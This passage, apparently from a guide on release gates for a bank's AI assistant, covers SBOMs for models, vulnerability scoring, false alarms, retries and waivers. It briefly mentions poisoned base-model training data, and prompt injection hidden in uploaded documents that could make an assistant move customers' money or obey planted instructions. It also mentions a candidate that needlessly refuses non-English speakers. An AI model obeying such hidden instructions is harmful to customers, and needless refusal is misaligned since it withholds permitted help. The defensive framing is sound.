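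According to CISA, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2027 as the start date. The requirement will probably affect the bank mainly through software it buys. Suppliers may not share their technical documentation with customers, so the bank should ask for the SBOM in its contracts.

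### An entry for a fine-tuned model

The table shows part of an invented entry for the fraud screener, using elements from the G7 list.

| Element | Entry | What a gate can test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether it matches the release request |
| Model hash value | 9f2c... | Whether it matches the files |
| Model licence | Apache-2.0 | Whether the bank permits this licence |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from OpenBase-8B 2.1 | Whether the bank has approved the base model |
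| Model description: limitations | Less reliable on messages in Welsh | Nothing useful |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning, two rounds | Nothing useful |
| Dataset sensitivity | Personal financial data | Whether a privacy review exists |
| Security metrics | Resisted 94% of attacks | Whether the score meets a minimum, if the entry names the test |

The hash is the strongest check, because the gate can recompute it. The gate can only compare the author's licence entry with a list, so it would accept an incorrect entry if that licence was on the list. The entries on limitations and training can help a person decide whether the model suits a new purpose, but they don't give a gate a clear condition to test.

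The G7 document puts lineage and limitations in a single descriptive element and doesn't specify a file format. A program can't reliably find the base model's name in a paragraph of free text, so the bank should also list the base model as a separate component with its own identifier and hash.

### Why a severity limit blocks too much

A CVSS score describes how serious a vulnerability is, not how likely attackers are to use it. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) studied 28,377 vulnerabilities published between April 2022 and April 2023. A CVSS threshold of 7.0 flagged 16,182 of them, or 57%. Security companies' public reports showed that attackers had exploited 90 of the 28,377. The threshold caught 81 of these, so only about one in 200 flagged vulnerabilities had been reported as exploited.

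A gate on a whole product blocks even more often, because one component that fails the threshold is enough to block it. If a product has five known flaws and each has a 57% chance of scoring 7.0 or higher, the chance that the gate blocks it is 1 − 0.43⁵, or about 98.5%.

Two other sources can help narrow the rule. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers anywhere will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. US federal civilian agencies must repair newly listed flaws by a deadline, typically within two or three weeks. Shimizu and Hashimoto's combined rule treats a flaw as urgent if its CVSS score is at least 7.0 and it is either in the catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088.

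| Rule | Flaws flagged | Exploited flaws caught, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or higher | 16,182 | 81 |
| EPSS of 0.088 or higher | about 900 | 44 |
| In the KEV catalogue | about 105 | 78 |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 77 |

The combined rule flagged about 95% fewer flaws than the severity limit and missed only four more exploited ones. But the catalogue and the EPSS scores date from the last day of the study period. Attackers had already exploited many of these flaws by then, so a gate that checked the flaws when they were new would have done worse. EPSS added seven exploited flaws to the 78 in the catalogue, and the severity condition then removed eight. Shimizu and Hashimoto think it may have been wrong to remove two of those eight, because attackers could reach them over a network.

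Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, avoided this hindsight. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, excluded flaws already in the KEV catalogue, and counted how many of the rest joined it over the next 180 days. Of 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 joined the catalogue. The 5% of flaws with the highest EPSS scores included 16 of those 40, and the 5% with the highest CVSS scores included five.

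So many flaws had a CVSS score of exactly 9.8 that their publication order determined most of the CVSS list. A gate that flagged every flaw scoring 9.8 or higher would have caught nine of the 40, but it would have flagged 3,984 flaws in total, twice as many as were on the EPSS list.

Both lists missed 21 of the 40. For flaws published in early 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS three, too few to show which is better. Neither comparison covers the new version of EPSS, which has been in use since June 2026. The KEV catalogue is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in it, compared with 4,599 in a wider list from the company VulnCheck.

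An EPSS limit has to be low to be useful. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) examined 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue, using monthly EPSS scores up to December 2024. Only 244 had reached a score of 0.5 before they joined the catalogue, and 275 had no earlier score. Small probabilities also add up. A product with 30 flaws at 2% each would pass a limit of 8.8% per flaw, but if the flaws are independent, there is a 45% chance that attackers somewhere will exploit at least one within 30 days.

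A rule must also handle missing and conflicting scores. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study, 17.6% of the 2025 flaws still had no usable CVSS version 3 score after 30 days. A rule that blocks only scores of 7.0 or higher would let all of these flaws through, just as a missing test result can go unnoticed in a list of violations.

CVE-2025-68613 shows how scores can conflict. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8, and its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. It was added to the KEV catalogue in March 2026. A gate that used the database's own score when available and blocked only critical flaws would have blocked this one at first, then let it through once the 8.8 rating placed it below critical, even as its estimated likelihood of exploitation rose.

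### When a flaw does not affect the product

EPSS does not account for how a particular product uses a component. If the fraud screener reads only text and never calls a library's image functions, a flaw in those functions may be harmless to it. The supplier can declare this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which identifies the product and the flaw and gives a status, such as "affected" or "not affected". Suppliers can choose from standard reasons for "not affected". *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make these assessments, includes the absence of the vulnerable code as one of these reasons.

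Removing irrelevant findings can greatly shorten a scanner's report. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) scanned 20 of the most widely used Debian-based container images, which package a program with the system files it needs. Trivy, a popular scanner, reported 1,747 different CVEs, but only 263 after the researchers excluded Linux kernel packages. A container runs on its host machine's kernel, so flaws in its own kernel files don't affect it. The researchers applied this filter themselves. There seems to be no published measurement of how many findings suppliers' VEX statements remove in practice.

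Scanners also apply the statements incorrectly. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) gave scanners a statement that a flaw did not affect a certain library, then tested them on four applications that used it. The scanners should have dropped the finding for the one application that never reached the vulnerable code and kept it for the three that did, but no scanner got all four right. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) notes that few tools automatically process VEX data inside an SBOM in the common CycloneDX format. The study found no real SBOM that contained such data, although large companies such as Cisco publish separate VEX documents.

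A supplier also has an incentive to declare its product unaffected. The bank should accept signed statements only from suppliers it has approved, and keep a record of each finding that a statement removes.

### How accurate the lists are

All of these rules depend on a correct list of components. Prado and colleagues tested three SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each SBOM with the project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package the project installs. The table shows the average share of packages each generator listed.

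| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, the packages that developers use to build or test a program. Leaving them out is reasonable for a list of what runs in production, but Syft did so inconsistently. It omitted them for a project that used the npm package manager and included them for projects that used Yarn or pnpm. The bank could therefore get a different verdict after changing its package manager.

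When a project had no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM. A scan of an empty SBOM finds no vulnerabilities, so the product passes any severity limit. The gate should therefore reject empty SBOMs and check that others include a few components the bank knows are in the product.

None of the three generators recorded a supplier for any component, though the 2021 guidelines already called for one. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) also found that SBOM tools were generally inaccurate on suppliers and licences. A gate that required every field in CISA's new list would reject the unedited output of all three generators.

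Different scanners also report different vulnerabilities for the same software. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven tools on the same 48 container images. The totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 vulnerabilities, and even the two most similar tools shared only 69% of their combined findings, mainly, it seemed, because the tools use different databases.

Mixing tools can make the problem worse. When Bufalino and colleagues gave one company's scanner an SBOM from another company's generator, it always found fewer vulnerabilities than with a matching SBOM, and often found none. Trivy, for instance, finds nothing unless the SBOM has an entry identifying the operating system. The bank can test for this by adding a component with a well-known critical flaw to a trial build and checking whether the gate blocks it.

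Critics sometimes complain that companies produce SBOMs that nobody reads, but there seems to be no study of how often this happens. Scanning every SBOM automatically puts at least part of it to use, though a person still has to read the fields on limitations and intended use.

### What carries over to models

Vulnerability gates work despite these problems because software has a shared catalogue that gives each flaw a number, a list of affected versions and usually a severity score. Models have no such agreed catalogue for behavioural flaws. If a researcher discovers that an open model ignores signs of fraud in messages that claim to come from the police, the flaw has no standard number or severity, and there may be no repaired version to install. The G7 list's element for known vulnerabilities is only a link, for example to the supplier's own security pages.

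Even with a catalogue, matching names would not show whether the bank's model has the flaw. Fine-tuning might have removed it or made it worse, and the prompt or an outside filter might prevent it from causing harm. The bank would have to test its own version, as it does for any other behaviour.

An SBOM is more useful for tracing affected systems. Suppose the base model's developer announces that someone poisoned its training data. If the bank has an SBOM for every system, it can search them for the base model to find the fraud screener and any other system built on that model. It can then test those systems or take them offline, and block new releases that contain the poisoned model. The search depends on the lineage entry, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. If a supplier hosts the poisoned model under its own product name, the bank won't find it unless the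 supplier discloses the base model.

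## False alarms and alert fatigue

If a severity limit flags about 200 flaws for each one attackers are known to have used, it will block many releases, and developers will soon stop reading its reports. They will have alert fatigue, which means they stop investigating alarms because most earlier ones were false. At the bank, a developer with alert fatigue would see that the gate had blocked a prompt and restart the job without opening the failed conversations.

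The bank can measure this as the share of blocks that developers retry or bypass before anyone has read the failed cases. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, defines an equivalent measure, the "uninvestigated rate", as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

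Suppose 2% of candidates are unsafe, and the gate blocks 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it blocks 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of its 116 blocks, or about 16%, are correct, so a developer who assumes that every block is a mistake will usually be right.

If the gate blocks only 2% of good candidates, it stops about 20 of them, and 48% of its blocks are correct. Most people would expect a much higher share of correct blocks from a gate with those error rates, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. According to the survey of security alerts, a researcher named Axelsson worked out the fallacy's consequences for that field.

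The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how many candidates are unsafe. If 20% were unsafe, 92% of blocks would be correct for the gate that wrongly blocks 2% of safe candidates. So as a team gets better at writing safe prompts, a growing share of its gate's blocks will be wrong, even if the gate stays the same.

Adding checks increases false alarms. If ten independent checks each block 2% of safe candidates, a safe candidate passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so together the checks block about 18% of safe candidates. If 2% of all candidates are unsafe and the checks together catch 90% of those, only about 9% of blocked candidates are unsafe.

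Real checks are seldom independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of unreliable software tests fail in clusters averaging 13.5 tests each. The bank's ten checks might all use the same grader, so one fault in it could make several fail at once. Such overlap would lower the share of good candidates stopped, from 18% if the checks were independent to 2% if all ten always failed together.

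A published "false positive rate" can mean either the share of good candidates that a gate blocks or the share of its blocks that are wrong. In the first example, the gate blocks 10% of good candidates, and 84% of its blocks are wrong.

### Meta's Service Health Checker

The most detailed account of a company reducing false alarms in its release gates comes from Meta, which owns Facebook. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the Service Health Checker, which every code and configuration change must pass on its way into production. It works during the rollout, like Google's canary service. Each check has three parts:

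- a metric query, such as the rate of failed requests, with blanks that the deployment system fills in with the machines that received the change and a matching control group;
- thresholds, which can be fixed limits or comparisons with the control group, and which can include a rule for missing data;
- a workflow predicate, which specifies the stages of the rollout where the check applies.

The workflow predicate helps prevent false alarms by letting a team skip a check on the smallest canaries, which get too little traffic for a meaningful result. When a check fails, most pipelines roll back the change, and some pause and call an engineer.

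Once Meta was using the system widely, false alarms became the main problem in running it. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them. Some checks ran on groups of machines too small to give stable results. Others failed because of faults in another team's service, which the check's owner could not fix. Checks also went out of date as the services changed. Engineers stopped investigating alarms from the noisy checks, and each false alarm delayed the releases queued behind it. *AlertGuardian* (2026) also attributes false alarms to oversensitive thresholds at another large company, where about 200 systems had accumulated 200,000 alert rules.

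To fix this, Meta first had to find out which verdicts were wrong. Every day, a program compares the checker's verdicts with what happened afterwards, such as how an engineer classified the alert and whether the team tried the same change again after a rollback. It labels each verdict as a true or false positive, then estimates each check's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real problems it catches). A catalogue shows owners which of their checks perform poorly.

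Before changing a check, its owner can replay the new version on 30 days of stored measurements, taken every minute. The replay covers both ordinary days and known incidents, so the owner can see how many false alarms the change would have avoided and how many real problems it would have missed.

Over one year, the programme reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues don't define the rate, but it is probably the share of failure verdicts that were wrong. The programme labels verdicts, and two senior engineers checked the rate by classifying 500 random failures. That sample can't be used to calculate the share of healthy rollouts the system blocked. If this interpretation is right, about 97% of failure verdicts pointed to a real problem by the end of the year. If 2.7% were instead the share of healthy rollouts blocked, and 2% of candidates were bad, a gate that caught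 90% of the bad ones would be right in only about 40% of its blocks.

KL and colleagues don't report recall for the same year, so some of the improvement could have come from looser thresholds that also miss more real problems, a danger they discuss. The labels may also be wrong for some bad changes. If a team retries one after a rollback and it passes by luck, the first verdict may look like a false alarm.

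The bank could copy the labelling and the replay, but both would take more work per release. Meta's examples concern errors, crashes and load, and a second attempt often shows whether the alarm was real. When the bank's gate blocks a prompt that might lead the assistant to recommend a fund, nobody sees what customers would have been told, so a person has to read the failed conversations and decide. A team that tests five candidates a month would also need far more than thirty days of history, so the bank would have to keep the answers and scores from every run for years.

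Most service owners at Meta never changed the default check that came with a new service, so it became the most common check in production. KL and colleagues say they underrated the importance of defaults for too long, and that improving them did more overall than helping individual owners write better checks. Documentation, a chat channel and office hours also brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did.

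Better defaults also have drawbacks. A mistake in a default affects every team at once, and a generic check covers only what the services have in common. The bank could give every assistant a standard test for leaked account data, but it would still need someone to write the tests for investment advice.

### Google's limits for static analysis

Static analysis tools look for likely bugs in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains that Google's limit on false alarms depends on what the alarm interrupts. Checks that stop code from compiling must have no "effective false positives", while those that post comments during code review may have up to 10%. A broken build is a serious disruption, whereas developers in a review expect some imperfect feedback and are prepared to make changes.

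An effective false positive is any report that leads to no positive action by the developer, so even a correct report counts as one if the developer misunderstands it. In 2014, Google added a check on a text-formatting function. About once a week somebody complained that the check was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to state which placeholder the function accepts.

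Google arrived at these limits after three failed attempts to introduce a tool called FindBugs. Engineers seldom used a dashboard of its warnings. In 2009, hundreds of them spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the backlog. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%. Google then posted the warnings in code reviews, where false positives made developers lose confidence in the tool.

In the system that followed, a developer can click "Not useful" on a finding, and a reviewer can click "Please fix". If the "Not useful" clicks for an analyser exceed 10%, the team switches it off until its author improves it. Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives at just below 5%. It also stopped displaying compiler warnings because developers ignored them, and now shows only checks that break the build or appear in code review. A company that makes its noisy gates advisory should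 expect developers to ignore them too, unless the reports appear somewhere people already have to read.

Google's percentages measure the share of alarms that are false, so they can be compared with the 84% in the first example. That is more than eight times Google's 10% limit for review comments. To meet that limit, the gate in the example could block only one good candidate in 490. Sampling error prevents a gate that relies on a few hundred sampled answers from achieving this for candidates near its threshold.

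A static check is easier to trust than most model tests. It gives the same result every time and points to a line of code, so a developer can often judge the result in seconds. The bank's search for planted account numbers is similar, and the bank can reasonably hold it to Google's standard for compiler errors. A grader's opinion on whether a reply amounts to investment advice is more like a review comment.

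### Flaky tests

A flaky test both passes and fails on the same code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so about 15 would fail without a real fault in the code. Of the changes from passing to failing, 84% involved a flaky test. Developers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests, and some found out only later that their code was broken.

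Developers keep rerunning failed builds because they are usually right to suspect a false alarm. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,960 open-source Java projects. Excluding builds that had only been waiting for approval, they found 52,610 rerun builds, 68% of which changed outcome with no change to the code. The median wait for a final result was two hours for these builds, compared with two minutes for others. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time.

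Flaky tests still find real bugs. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) examined 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*. Tests that were flaky at some point revealed more than a third of all regression faults. The researchers also tested software that predicts which tests are flaky, and its predictions had a precision of 99.2%. Yet a team that dismissed every failure the software attributed to flakiness would have missed 76.2% of the regression faults. Flaky failures vastly outnumbered real ones, so the software could mislabel most of the real ones and still have high precision.

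The evidence on dependency alerts is thinner. Many of the repositories in Santos-Grueiro's study had exempted releases from pnpm's provenance rule, but some of those exemptions were surely sensible, so the number of exemptions doesn't show how many real warnings developers ignore.

Flaky tests resemble model gates more closely than static analysis does, because their results also vary from run to run. In ordinary software, the test or the network may cause the variation even though the program works correctly, but with a model gate the cause is often the model itself. If the bank's assistant leaks a balance in one run out of five, customers will encounter leaks too.

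### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of research on ignored alarms. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for instance, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

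Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the same review, the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two blood thinners produced half of all the alerts, so correcting one rule could have removed many of the unnecessary ones.

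Researchers disagree about whether people stop responding to alerts because they get too many to sort through or because they get used to seeing the same one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

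Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time, although only six were suitable for this test. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but also an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The evidence that volume matters is mixed, but avoiding repeated alerts is an easy precaution. If six of the bank's checks fail because one grader is down, the developer should get one message.

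Hospital override rates are a poor predictor of how often developers will bypass a gate. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and could dismiss them immediately. A developer might see a few dozen blocks a year, and a blocked candidate stays blocked until someone acts.

A closer parallel is an alert that doctors can hardly override. Penn Medicine describes a trial of one that warned against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. After 57.2% of these alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received a drug when they needed it, though none came to harm. A blocking gate can likewise delay an urgent repair.

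### Fewer checks and severity tiers

The bank could reduce false alarms by blocking on fewer checks. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of good candidates, three independent checks would stop about 6% of them, compared with 18% for ten. But the bank would no longer block candidates for the problems that the other seven checks detect.

According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center switched off all its intermediate-severity drug-interaction warnings and kept the severe ones. The share of orders that produced any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but alert acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Clinicians did not pay more attention to other kinds of alert, and they accepted slightly fewer allergy warnings.

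The hospital also lost some warnings that had been stopping prescriptions. Among orders with a single alert, the acceptance rate for interaction warnings nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number accepted fell from 398 in the five months before the change to 175 in the five months after it. The study didn't measure harm to patients, so some of the lost warnings may have been trivial. A team that judges its gate only by the share of blocks that are correct would miss this kind of loss.

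A less drastic option is to keep all the checks but vary the response by severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two medical centres that used the same source of interaction warnings. Clinicians complied with 29% of warnings at the centre that displayed them differently by severity, and with 10% at the other. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% is partly a result of the design, because the top tier included hard stops. The figures for moderately severe warnings, also 29% and 10%, are more informative, although the two centres may have differed in other ways.

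A bank could sort failures into tiers, automatically blocking a model that leaks data, sending doubtful investment advice to a reviewer, and only reporting a clumsy tone. Meta is moving in this direction by adding to each verdict how far the candidate missed the threshold and how widespread the failures were. The weakness of tiers is that somebody has to rank the harms in advance. Developers will learn to skip the bottom tier, so a problem ranked too low may go unread for months.

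### Retrying until the gate passes

Teams most commonly handle flaky tests by rerunning them automatically. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times and lets the build through if any rerun passes. Google has an option that reports a failure only after a test fails three times in a row. Micco warns that this encourages developers to neglect their flaky tests, and that a real failure in a 15-minute test will take 45 minutes to be reported.

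For a safety gate, the more serious problem is false passes. An unsafe candidate stays blocked only if it fails every attempt. If the gate catches it 90% of the time, the chance that it fails all three of three attempts is 0.9³, or 73%, so the false pass rate rises from 10% to 27%. The table applies this calculation to the gate from the first example, which blocks 10% of good candidates per run, and assumes that the runs are independent.

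| Attempts allowed | Good candidates blocked | Unsafe candidates passed | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 47% | over 99.9% |

Reruns make the gate's failures far more credible, and with six attempts developers would see almost no false alarms. But nearly half of the unsafe candidates would reach customers, and a company that tracked only false alarms would count the change as a success because it wouldn't see those releases.

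If the bank reruns the same test cases, the attempts won't be fully independent, because a candidate that consistently fails certain cases will fail them again. The real changes would therefore be smaller than those in the table. Retrying is most dangerous when faults are intermittent. An assistant that leaks an account balance in one of every five runs of the suite passes a single run 80% of the time, but it passes at least one of three runs 99% of the time.

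Taking the majority verdict of three runs is safer. At the same error rates, this reduces both false blocks and false passes from 10% to 2.8%, and the third run is needed only when the first two disagree. A majority vote is still wrong for a veto, where a leak in any run should count. The bank can also limit automatic reruns to failures unrelated to the candidate, such as a lost network connection or a grader that timed out. Ge and Zhang found that network problems were among the most common causes of flaky builds.

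### Checks that never find anything

A check that has never found a real problem may still be needed, because its record may be too short to show otherwise. Suppose a bank tests 50 candidate versions of its assistant a year, and instructions hidden in a document can make one candidate in 1,000 send customers' money to a stranger. Even a check that catches every case of this fault has an 86% chance of finding none in three years.

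Suppose a company checks 50 candidate models a year for a fault that affects one in 1,000. The check catches 90% of faulty candidates and blocks 1% of good ones. A false block costs £2,000 in delay, and a faulty release would cost £10 million. The check therefore costs about £1,000 a year in false blocks and prevents an expected annual loss of £450,000. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the check would still be worth keeping if only one candidate in 400,000 had the fault.

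About 92% of this check's blocks would be false, but the false alarms would come only about once every two years, too seldom to tire anyone. The bank can have a security specialist investigate each block instead of leaving it to a developer who wants to ship. Under Google's 10% rule, the bank would switch the check off, but that rule suits checks that produce thousands of findings about minor bugs.

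If a catastrophic-risk check fires often, the bank has to make it more accurate, because people will otherwise ignore it, however valuable it is in theory. Google automatically quarantines tests that are too flaky, so that they no longer block releases, and files a bug to have them fixed. Micco concedes that this could easily hide a real fault. If the bank quarantined a check, it would need a substitute, such as testing every candidate manually or temporarily barring the assistant from making payments.

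A check that never fires may be broken. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in hospital alert systems often last a long time and are hardest to notice when they stop alerts from appearing. Common causes included software upgrades and staff accidentally disabling a rule.

The bank can test the quiet check by submitting a candidate with the fault planted in it. For example, it can remove a candidate's payment limits in the test environment. If the check misses the fault, the bank should repair it. If another blocking check reliably catches the same planted faults in several forms, the bank can remove the quiet check and lose very little.

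## Overrides, waivers and emergency releases

Suppose the bank's gate blocks a new version of the customer assistant on Thursday, but the same version is serving customers on Friday. If the log records only "failed" and then "deployed", a reader can't tell why it was released, and some possible explanations are much more worrying than others.

### Four ways to release after a failure

The check itself may have been wrong, for example because a test case still gave last year's overdraft fee as the correct answer. The owner of the test set fixes the case, records the reason, and reruns both the candidate and the baseline. If the candidate then passes, the bank hasn't overridden anything. A supplier's VEX statement that a flaw doesn't affect its product is similar, because it disputes the finding instead of accepting the risk. The reason for a genuine correction doesn't depend on which candidate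 is being tested.

If the check was right, the bank may still accept the problem temporarily, but it needs a waiver, which is an approved exception with a stated scope and end date. If there is no time to get a waiver in an emergency, a break-glass bypass lets an authorised person release the model immediately and justify the release afterwards.

The remaining route is to edit the release rule so that 93% is enough where it used to require 95%.

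| Act | Who acts | What the record should show | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a check | The check's owner | The fault, the fix and the new results | It doesn't, because the check is now right |
| Granting a waiver | Someone with authority to accept the risk | The failed check, reason, scope and safeguards | On a fixed date, or earlier if a repair ships |
| Breaking glass | An administrator or on-call engineer | Who, when and why, plus a later review | After one deployment |
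| Lowering the threshold | Anyone who can edit the rule | The evidence for the new number, though often only the number changes | It doesn't, unless someone raises it again |

Lowering the threshold is the most damaging of these because it applies to every later candidate. With 200 test cases, a candidate that would pass 92% of all such requests has a 7% chance of meeting a 95% floor and a 36% chance of meeting a 93% floor. Some reductions are justified, for instance when repeated runs of the baseline show that the old threshold was within its run-to-run variation. A team can separate these from unjustified reductions by holding the candidate whose failure prompted the change to the old threshold, so that it still needs a waiver.

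### What the platforms offer

On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a team can require a person to approve each deployment to production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that the team can list up to six reviewers, only one of whom has to approve. An optional setting prevents people from approving deployments they started. By default, administrators can bypass these rules, so a team that doesn't want them to must turn that ability off.

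GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, written for an older server edition, gives the steps for a bypass. The administrator chooses to start all waiting jobs, selects the environments, enters a reason, and clicks "I understand the consequences, start deploying". This works only while the deployment is waiting. If the safety tests run in an earlier job that the deployment depends on, a failed test normally ends the run before the deployment starts waiting. The administrator would then have to edit the workflow file, which is harder for a reviewer to spot.

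GitHub's rulesets, which control changes to a repository, have two kinds of exception. A standard bypass is a deliberate act that shows prominently in the audit log. An exemption, which GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced for trusted automation such as migration bots, "silently skips enforcement". GitHub's *Push protection exemptions for roles, teams, and apps* (2026) describes a similar exemption from the check for leaked passwords and keys. When someone with that exemption uploads a secret, GitHub creates no bypass request. An exemption may be sensible for a bot that makes thousands of routine changes, but it is a poor choice for any account that can change the bank's prompts, because a developer who can direct the bot also gets its exemption.

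Teams can also require contributors to request approval before uploading restricted content. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* says that designated reviewers then have seven days to approve or deny the request before it expires. The same page describes a 180-day history of changes to each ruleset, which would reveal whether someone had relaxed a rule. However, the files that administrators can download from this history omit the bypass list, so an auditor working only from them wouldn't learn who was allowed to skip the rules.

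Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, which blocks container images that violate a company's policy, has a break-glass option for each deployment. On Kubernetes, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, an engineer adds a label to the pod's specification. The system starts the pod and logs the event, which can trigger an alert. On Cloud Run, a related service, the engineer must also enter a justification. Google Cloud warns that adding the justification directly to the service's configuration file can unintentionally cause all later deployments to bypass the policy with the same justification.

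Model registries record approval as a status. In SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, a model version can be pending, approved or rejected. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that with the company's project templates, changing a version from rejected to approved starts its deployment. The approved status looks the same whether the version passed a second test or somebody released it despite the failed one, and the comment field where they could explain why is optional. An organization can fix this by allowing only the pipeline to approve versions, and by having the pipeline require either a pass or a valid waiver.

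### A waiver record

Suppose that the assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents that customers upload. The bank has a candidate that repairs this, but it refuses too many reasonable requests from customers who write in languages other than English. A waiver for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | customer-assistant 4.7, digest 6be1... |
| Failed check | Pass rate for customers writing in another language |
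| Required and actual result | At least 95% of 150 cases; 137 passed (91.3%) |
| Nature of the failures | 13 needless refusals; no leaks and no investment advice |
| Reason for release | Stops hidden instructions from controlling the assistant |
| Alternatives considered | Turn off uploads (mortgage applicants need them); repair first (about two weeks) |
| Safeguard | Staff take over when the assistant refuses one of these customers |
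| Lowest score allowed | 91% |
| Requested by | Developer of the candidate |
| Approved by | Head of customer service |
| Start and end | 12 November to 12 December 2026 |
| Ends early if | A repaired version passes, or related complaints exceed 20 a week |
| Responsible for the repair | Named engineer |
| Renewals | None so far; one allowed, with new evidence |

The gate should read this record itself, so that nobody has to turn off the check. In Rego, the policy language from the earlier examples, the rule could be:

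```
satisfied(check) if input.results[check].passed

satisfied(check) if {
    some w in data.waivers
    w.check == check
    w.artifact == input.artifact
    input.results[check].score >= w.lowest_score
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(w.ends)
}
```

A check is satisfied if the candidate passed it, or if a current waiver covers that check for that exact artifact and the score is no lower than the waiver allows. The waiver doesn't apply to the next candidate, because that candidate has a different digest. It doesn't apply to a crashed test either, because a missing score makes the comparison fail.

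The end date in this rule only prevents a later promotion, and by 12 December the candidate has been in production for a month. Rolling back would restore the flaw that the release repaired. The bank therefore needs a daily job that alerts the approver to expired waivers on live versions. It could also hold the team's other releases, apart from urgent fixes, until the repair ships.

A 2014 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows how little a written policy achieves without such mechanisms. *Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions*, by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), examined how officials made exceptions to security requirements. The policy allowed an exception only if meeting the requirement was infeasible or not cost-effective, and it set every exception to expire after a year.

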